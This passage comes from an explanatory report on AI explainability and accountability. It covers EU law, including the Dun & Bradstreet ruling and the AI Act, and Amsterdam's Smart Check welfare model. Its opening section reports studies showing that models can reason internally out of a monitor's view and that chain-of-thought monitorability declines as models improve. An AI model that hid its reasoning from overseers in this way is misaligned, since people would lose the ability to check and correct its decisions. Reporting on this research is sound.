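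The same run affects how to read the older hint studies. GPT-6 Astra answered 89% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 got about 82% in Young's test with its reasoning written out. Questions that might once have required written steps no longer do. When the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose by another 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, so the extra work must have happened inside the network, where someone reading the text could not follow it.

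In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what the chain contains. Models can do more without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, and lowering it is a central aim of the first and largest stage of training. Some changes in the network's design also let models do more without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what the chain contains. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

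draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. If it holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the training that makes a model better at everything else also makes its written steps less necessary.

Some tasks still require written steps. GPT-6 Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles without them, so when it solves a hard puzzle with written steps, those steps probably helped it reach the answer. Assessing a loan application probably does not require them, since a loan officer can assess a simple one in well under 40 minutes. Mathematics is an uncertain guide to other work, but a bank should not assume that its model needed the reasoning it wrote.

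### What a fluent but inaccurate account would pass

The table applies the definitions to two versions of the bank's paragraphs, again treating them as the only account of the decision. One version discusses the applicant's debts, which had some effect, but leaves out the note that reversed the decision. The other attributes the decision to her short time in her job, which had no effect.

| Definition | Leaves out the note | Blames the job |
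|---|---|---|
| NIST, Explanation | Passes | Passes |
| NIST, Meaningful | Passes | Passes |
| NIST, Explanation Accuracy | Fails | Fails |
| ISO/IEC, 2022 | Doubtful, because debt is a real factor but not the decisive one | Fails |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Probably passes | Fails, unless her time in the job could have been enough for a refusal |
| German roadmap, 2020 | Fails, because it leaves out a factor that led to the decision | Fails |
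| Aviation roadmap | Fails, because she cannot rely on it | Fails |

Chazette and colleagues' definition would probably let both versions through if the bank measured understanding only with a questionnaire.

The version that leaves out the note fares best under the 2025 ISO/IEC specification. Her debts had some effect on the decision, so the paragraphs contain part of a rationale. They might also count as a justification, which only has to be sufficient for the decision. The bank could check this by deleting the note, keeping the paragraphs and asking the model to finish. If it still recommends a refusal, the paragraphs are sufficient, even though the model would not have written them without the note. This could happen in practice, because Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it.

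## European law: the AI Act and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls her CK, when she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The agency also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

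The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK a proper explanation. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information, and lost in October 2019. That decision became final, but the agency provided nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declared that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, so the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide exactly what the agency had to tell her.

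The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the agency had really used that formula. The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether the law required this much disclosure.

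### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but doesn't define the phrase. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the personal data, must provide this information.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed CK the explanation, even though it only calculated the score and the phone operator turned her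 down.

The Court of Justice interpreted the phrase from its wording, context and purpose. To interpret the wording, it compared the different language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can suggest both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the court adopted both meanings.

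The context includes another GDPR article, which requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The purpose is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

The Court concluded that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It called this a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result of the decision. A general description of the system would therefore not be enough, though the "and/or" in NIST's Explanation principle could allow it.

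The word "actually" makes accuracy a legal requirement, so the fictional bank's false letter about length of employment would not meet it. A "justification" under the 2025 ISO/IEC specification probably wouldn't either, because it need not describe what affected the system. The Court also held that if the profile behind the phone operator's refusal differed from the result the agency had shown CK, the agency had to explain the difference.

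### Why a formula is not enough

The Court said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets these requirements, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This rules out a printout of a neural network's parameters, but it may not rule out the fictional bank's formula, which has only three inputs. The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so a bank could still send a simple one with a plain-language explanation.

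The judges also held that the complexity of the processing does not relieve a controller of the duty to explain. A bank that uses a large neural network to refuse loans automatically therefore can't just give the applicant a technical file. It must tell her which of her data the network used and "how they have been used", in the words of the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

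The Court of Justice suggested one way to do this. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court did not make this kind of counterfactual explanation compulsory.

The suggestion is sensible, but a counterfactual alone can leave out things the applicant needs to know. The Vienna expert's list of CK's data included her date of birth, address and sex. Suppose the agency told her only that she would have passed with less debt, when her address had also lowered her score. She would probably want to contest the use of her address more than the figure for her debt, but she wouldn't know from the letter that the agency had used it. The fictional bank's short letter similarly omits the fact that the model used the applicant's income.

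The ruling gave CK less help with verifying the information she receives. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be "meaningless and useless" if controllers could give incorrect information that no one could check. The Court of Justice replied that she can check her own personal data under a different part of the same article. It did not give her a right to see the list of other people's scores, so she might know what procedure the agency claims to have applied but be unable to test that claim herself.

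### Trade secrets

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their personal data whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

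This arrangement partly solves the verification problem. An official with the formula and the comparison scores could recalculate CK's result and check whether the agency's account was true, without giving her the formula. But the ruling doesn't require the official to do this, and a small authority may not have anyone who can. CK's dispute needed a court-appointed expert, even though the contract was worth only 120 euros a year.

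The Court of Justice left it to the court in Vienna to decide whether Dun & Bradstreet's formula was a trade secret and what exactly CK should receive.

### From "explicability" to the AI Act

The AI Act took much of its vocabulary from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which a high-level expert group wrote for the European Commission. The guidelines set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability meant that processes should be transparent, organizations should be open about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect.

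The expert group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a black box produced a particular output. For such cases it suggested other measures, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. In 2019, European policy therefore already included the idea of offering transparency when a full explanation is impossible. The group also said that the amount of explicability needed depends on how serious a wrong output would be.

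The guidelines then turned the four principles into seven practical requirements. Transparency replaced "explicability" as a heading, and it comprises traceability, explainability and communication. Recital 27 of the AI Act repeats the seven requirements and describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", while making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. It adds that deployers should be informed of the system's capabilities and limitations, and affected people of their rights.

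A recital gives the reasons for a law and helps courts interpret it but creates no duties, so recital 27 alone does not require anyone to give an explanation. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments had put nearly the same sentence on transparency in an article, and *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the draft, quotes it as the meaning of transparency under the Act. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines that most regulators issued. The contrast is weaker for the transparency sentence, which moved from non-binding guidelines to a non-binding recital.

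### What the provider owes the deployer

Article 13 creates duties between businesses. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents this requirement as a response to opacity and complexity, and says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works.

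Most of the detail in Article 13 concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. They must also describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore doesn't clearly require a provider to build an explanation function if the deployer can interpret the output in some other way.

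The Act doesn't define "interpret". In NIST's 2023 sense, a loan officer could interpret a score of 18 if the manual gave the threshold of 30 and showed how often past customers with similar scores had failed to repay. The officer would then know what the score meant for the bank but not why this applicant got it. If "interpret" means understanding how the inputs produced the score, the manual would have to provide much more. In either case, the applicant has no claim under Article 13, although a poor manual may harm her if it leaves the officer unable to answer her questions.

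### What the deployer owes the person affected

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out when a person affected by a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers both credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure.

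Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in one respect, because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. If a loan officer considers the score and then refuses the loan, the GDPR right may not apply but Article 86 can. However, Article 86 seems to require a less detailed explanation. A bank might comply by writing that its system calculated a score, that a loan officer reviewed it, and that missed payments and debt were the main elements of the decision. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the bank would also have to describe the procedure it actually applied and let the applicant understand which of her data it used.

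Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms in society, argues that the article's practical impact may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling leaves fewer cases for Article 86, because the GDPR already covers scores that count as automated decisions in themselves.

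Article 86 would fit CK's case badly, because it is uncertain whether the credit agency or the phone operator, if either, would be the deployer that made the decision. The agency ran the system, but the operator refused the contract and may have received only a number from the agency.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller | The person whose data it processed, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form |
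| AI Act, recital 27 | Nobody | Nobody | A description of transparency for use in interpretation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### The position in late 2026

The GDPR right applies now. Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU had first amended it through a law known as the digital omnibus. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

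The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most duties for high-risk systems. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 13 is in the second section, so no provider has to comply with it yet.

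The omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium), had told consumers to expect the Article 86 right from 2 August 2026. The amended Act gives no different date, so on paper the right has applied since then.

Article 86 may apply to almost no systems in practice. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. One could argue that it applies without those rules, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III. But the transitional rules, reprinted in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also limit its scope. For high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III applies, the Act covers operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly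 after that date.

If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every credit scoring system now in use predates it, so a bank could keep using its present system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it made no significant change. The wording is loose, since different sections of Chapter III have different dates, and a court might read it more narrowly. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

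The GDPR could change as well. The Commission proposed amendments to it in the same package, and these were still under negotiation when the omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### How far the standards have come

Parliament and Council gave the late delivery of standards as one reason for the delay. The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management systems for AI providers (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

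The second part of another standard, EN 18229, covers transparency and is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, its scope is terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organizations that put AI systems on the market. The title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the first part, on logging, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a September draft of the third part, on human oversight. In the meantime, a provider could consult ISO/IEC 12792, but it sets no minimum level of disclosure.

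Once each draft standard is finished, the European Commission will still review its substance before listing it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, a listed standard creates a presumption of compliance only with Articles 9 to 15. The transparency standard could therefore determine what satisfies Article 13, but a bank could not use it to prove that a letter to an applicant satisfies Article 86.

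### Does the Act need a definition?

Article 3 of the 2024 Act defines 68 terms, but not explainability, interpretability or transparency. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) treats explainability as one of the Act's underlying principles and finds that the exact requirements are still to be determined. Walke, Bennek and Winkler also found the provisions too abstract. A provider designing a system in 2026 has to guess how much explanation "sufficiently transparent" will require.

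The usual reply is that courts and standards bodies can work out the meaning in context, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling is good evidence for this. The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful information about the logic involved" either, yet the Court derived a fairly demanding duty from it, relying partly on a recital that mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A future court could use recital 27 in the same way. It could also find the purpose of Article 86 in recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

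A definition of explainability in the AI Act might not have lasted. The 2024 Act defined "safety component", but the European Parliament and Council rewrote that definition two years later because it wasn't clear enough. A single definition of explainability would also have had to suit both the loan officer who reads a manual and the applicant who reads a letter. The short ISO/IEC definition suits both only because it doesn't specify who must understand what.

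But settling the law's meaning in court is slow, and someone has to pay for it. CK won a final judgment in October 2019 and was still waiting in February 2025 to learn what it entitled her to. Few people would pursue a case about a phone contract for that long. All other applicants now benefit from the ruling, but for more than five years controllers could give answers with little information and argue that the law was unclear.

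Standards are quicker to use once they exist, but judges and legislators don't write them. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how it reviews the AI standards and how transparent and inclusive the drafting is. The standards also leave out the person who most needs help, the one affected by an AI decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Whether they do will depend on the courts, because no harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity with Article 86. The transitional rules may keep suitable cases from reaching the courts for years.

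Critics are right that the AI Act is too vague for applicants, but a general definition of explainability would do little to fix that. Article 86 could instead require the deployer to name the factors that actually influenced the decision, as the Court of Justice has required under the GDPR. Article 86 also needs a deadline, since it sets no time limit for answering a request. The GDPR gives a controller one month, which it can extend by two more in complex cases.

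## Amsterdam's welfare model: explainable, transparent and still abandoned

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Its developers built it to be explainable, and the city described it in a public register and gave its code to journalists. The city still abandoned the model in November 2023, after a pilot. Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, whose main story is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

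When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the first selection, flag fewer people and be right more often.

### A score that people can take apart

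Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. It added up values from a separate curve for each input, as Caruana and colleagues' model of pneumonia risk did. The training algorithm starts with flat curves and goes through the inputs one at a time, over many rounds. For each input, it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve.

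Suppose a model of this kind starts every applicant at −0.3. One applicant's past addresses add 0.5, her assets add 0.2, her earlier benefits subtract 0.1, and her other data add nothing. The total is 0.3, which the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−total), turns into a risk score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so she would be investigated. If her addresses had added only 0.3, her score would have been 0.52 and she would not have been flagged.

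These numbers are invented, but Smart Check did use assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses among its 15 inputs. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity.

An explanation taken from the curves is accurate because the model is the sum of those curves. Amsterdam promised in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, that the algorithm would show in a "transparent and explainable" way which data led to a flag. The entry describes training for staff who would use this information but doesn't mention giving the reasons to applicants.

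Rotterdam's earlier model was much harder to follow. According to Lighthouse Reports' analysis, it used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and added up the results of 500 decision trees. Each tree could check up to nine conditions involving different characteristics. The effect of a person's age could therefore depend on her language skills and neighborhood, so no single curve could show it.

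### The bias tests

Amsterdam wanted the same share of each group to be wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model flagged about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. It flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, 18 of them wrongly. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

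A different measure gives the opposite result. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 33% for other applicants. Nobody could have chosen between the two measures by reading the model's curves. The city chose to compare the shares of whole groups because investigations harm people who have done nothing wrong, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

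The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse for the other applications. This nearly removed the gap between the two groups but widened a gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

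The city also tested its caseworkers, which the Pulitzer Center story says organizations rarely do before deploying such systems. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Still men | Women |

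The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the analysis does not explain why the bias reversed. Everyone could see how the explainable model reached each score, but its main failure remained unexplained. The developers could have found which inputs produced the gap by comparing how much each one added to men's and women's scores, but this would not have shown why those inputs were a poor guide to women's applications.

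The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, but the accounts of bias may be compatible because the pilot was small. If it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women were wrongly flagged. With no underlying difference between men and women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men instead, a 22% gap would almost certainly be real.

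Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Whether uncertain evidence should stop a project is a matter of accountability, because it depends on who has to prove what to whom.

### Who the city had to answer to

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and the German roadmap's second edition uses almost the same one. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Here "explain" means that people give an account of what they did. An alderman can give or refuse such an account whether or not anyone understands the model.

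The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), first adopted in 2019, also separate accountability from transparency and explainability, which share one principle. Under the accountability principle, the organizations and people who develop or operate AI are accountable for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles. The OECD names these actors but no forum to which they must answer, so a city could endorse the principle without deciding who may question the city. The transparency and explainability principle covers the information that people need to challenge an output.

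Smart Check had two forums with very different powers. The first was the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021, the development team presented the model to the council, including the data, the inputs and the bias analysis. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to inputs such as year of birth, and to processing so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, even though the team had explained the model to the council in detail.

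The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. In Bovens's terms, the Participation Council could ask questions and pass judgment but not impose consequences.

Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after the city had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. In early November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. The council agreed to his decision the following April.

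| Step | Closest term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an explainable model | Explainability | People could see how each input changed a score |
| Presenting it to the Participation Council | Transparency, and part of accountability | The city dropped some inputs but continued |
| Publishing the register entry | Transparency | No reported effect on the decision |
| Measuring errors by group in the pilot | None of the three by itself | Raised the doubts about bias |
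| Giving journalists code and test results | Transparency | Readers learned the details in 2025 |
| The alderman's decision and the council's agreement | Accountability | Ended the project |

Accountability was the main reason Amsterdam abandoned the model, and the pilot supplied the evidence. The alderman expected people who could hold him politically accountable to ask questions he could not answer. The explainable design made the model easier to inspect, but none of the accounts attributes the decision to anything anyone learned from its curves.

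Caseworkers have faced less of this pressure. They took over again even though the city's own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, describes a plan to add random checks to the city's enforcement work to see whether bias plays a role. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

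### Does accountability need explanations?

Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that explanations help hold AI systems to account, because they let people check whether a decision used proper criteria. The paper also discusses statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees as alternatives, so it doesn't go as far as some readers, who treat explanation as a requirement for accountability.

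Evidence from Rotterdam supports the stronger claim as far as individuals are concerned. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) presents an independent committee's advice on that city's model. The committee found that officials could at best tell a selected resident how many of the model's decision trees had selected her because of her age and how many because of her living arrangements. It judged this explanation too complex to be meaningful and concluded that residents could not, in practice, object. It recommended simpler models and letters that state the selection criteria, such as an age range and a type of household.

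*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues instead that outsiders can check a procedure without seeing or understanding the model. Before using its model, a city would publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if anyone changed the model. For each applicant, the city would then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the score came from the committed model without disclosing the model or the applicant's data.

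In Amsterdam, this could have shown that the city used the same curves and threshold for everybody. It would reveal whether an official had secretly altered the rules for one neighborhood, which an explanation might miss. But a model can be biased even if the city applies it consistently. Kroll and colleagues also propose proofs that a model has certain fairness properties, if its designers can specify them in advance. This would have been difficult for the fairness measure the city chose, because nobody knew which flags were wrong until investigators had looked at the applications.

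Rotterdam's model also counts against the strong claim. The city's Court of Audit criticized the system in 2021, and members of the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked the government whether inputs such as low literacy could act as proxies for ethnic background (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021 and said that internal assessments had found bias it could not eliminate. Lighthouse Reports obtained the trained model only after the city agreed in autumn 2022 to hand it over. A forum can therefore judge a whole system from its inputs and results without understanding how it combines the inputs.

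A resident with a mistake in her file is in a different position, like the loan applicant whose repaid loan was still on record. If the city has recorded six addresses for her instead of two, proof that it followed its procedure will only confirm that the model used the wrong number. She needs to know why the model flagged her. That need is also why European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

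### Does transparency produce accountability?

Amsterdam gave outsiders more access than most governments do. European data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so journalists wrote tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement like it. The journalists had to trust the city, because they could not rule out that it had sent incorrect numbers, although they saw no sign of this.

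In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that such openness is not enough, because people who see inside a system may not understand it, and those who do may have no power to change it. For example, the Participation Council's members had seen the model and understood it well enough to name the inputs that worried them, but they could not stop it.

Ananny and Crawford add that systems change over time, so a disclosure may describe something that no longer exists. Similarly, the city last changed its register entry in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use, but the entry still describes Smart Check as treating groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selecting applications better than staff do. A resident who relied on this entry would learn what the city hoped before the pilot, but not how the pilot went.

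More openness or a right to appeal may not win people's trust either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change people's basic opposition to it.

Transparency is still useful. NIST treats it as a precondition for accountability, and the case supports that view, because the city council could not have judged a pilot it did not know about. The journalists' requests may also have made officials more careful, though this is hard to prove. Disclosure had the most effect when it reached people who could end the project. A public register might be more effective if it required the city to publish evaluation results and name the body that can suspend the system.

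### Answering for the explanation itself

Policy documents rarely specify who must answer for a bad explanation. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviews communications, reports, laws and standards from the EU, the US and the UK, starting in 2018, and compares them with research on explainability. It finds that policies often rely on coarse notions of explanation and treat explanation mainly as a tool for managing risk. The documents frequently mention "end users" without saying whether these are the users of the system or of the explanation, a group that would include welfare applicants.

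*Explainability in AI Policies* also criticizes how much discretion the rules leave to providers. It argues that a company with little interest in explainability may choose the easiest method, or highlight only the parts of its system that look compliant. The company may also prefer to give no explanation, because a claimant could use one against it in court.

Nannini and colleagues therefore want to hold the providers of explanations accountable for them. This would separate responsibility for the explanation from responsibility for the decision. The fictional bank would have to answer for its false letter about length of employment even if it was right to refuse the loan. A welfare department would have to answer for telling a resident that her assets triggered an investigation if the real reason was her addresses.

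The idea is good, but the study doesn't specify who would check the explanations or what would happen to a provider that failed. Its legal baseline relies on proposed laws, including the EU's AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling has filled part of the gap by requiring controllers to explain the procedure they actually applied.

Audits could supply some of the missing checks. Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, propose that auditors examine a system's explanations from four perspectives:

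- The technical perspective includes whether explanations are faithful to the system, whether they can adapt to different people, and whether any loss of accuracy is justified.
- The psychological perspective covers whether explanations are understandable, easy to use, suited to the situation and honest. An explanation that nudges people toward the deployer's preferred behavior would fail on honesty.
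- The legal perspective concerns compliance with data protection law and other rules.
- The ethical perspective asks whether the information lets people assign responsibility, detect discrimination and contest decisions.

Smart Check would probably do well on the technical questions, since the curves that explain its scores are the model itself. The ethical questions would be harder, because an investigator could see that a woman's assets had raised her score, but not that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. The auditor would also have to find out whether applicants received the reasons and could use them to object.

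Langer and colleagues call their dimensions a rough description and leave the procedures to future work, so two auditors could still reach different verdicts. Approval also didn't guarantee success in Amsterdam, where the consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project before it failed. An explainability audit would need to include results from real use, and auditors would need to report bad results to someone with the power to stop the system. Langer and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could make explainability audits compulsory and have an independent body carry them out.
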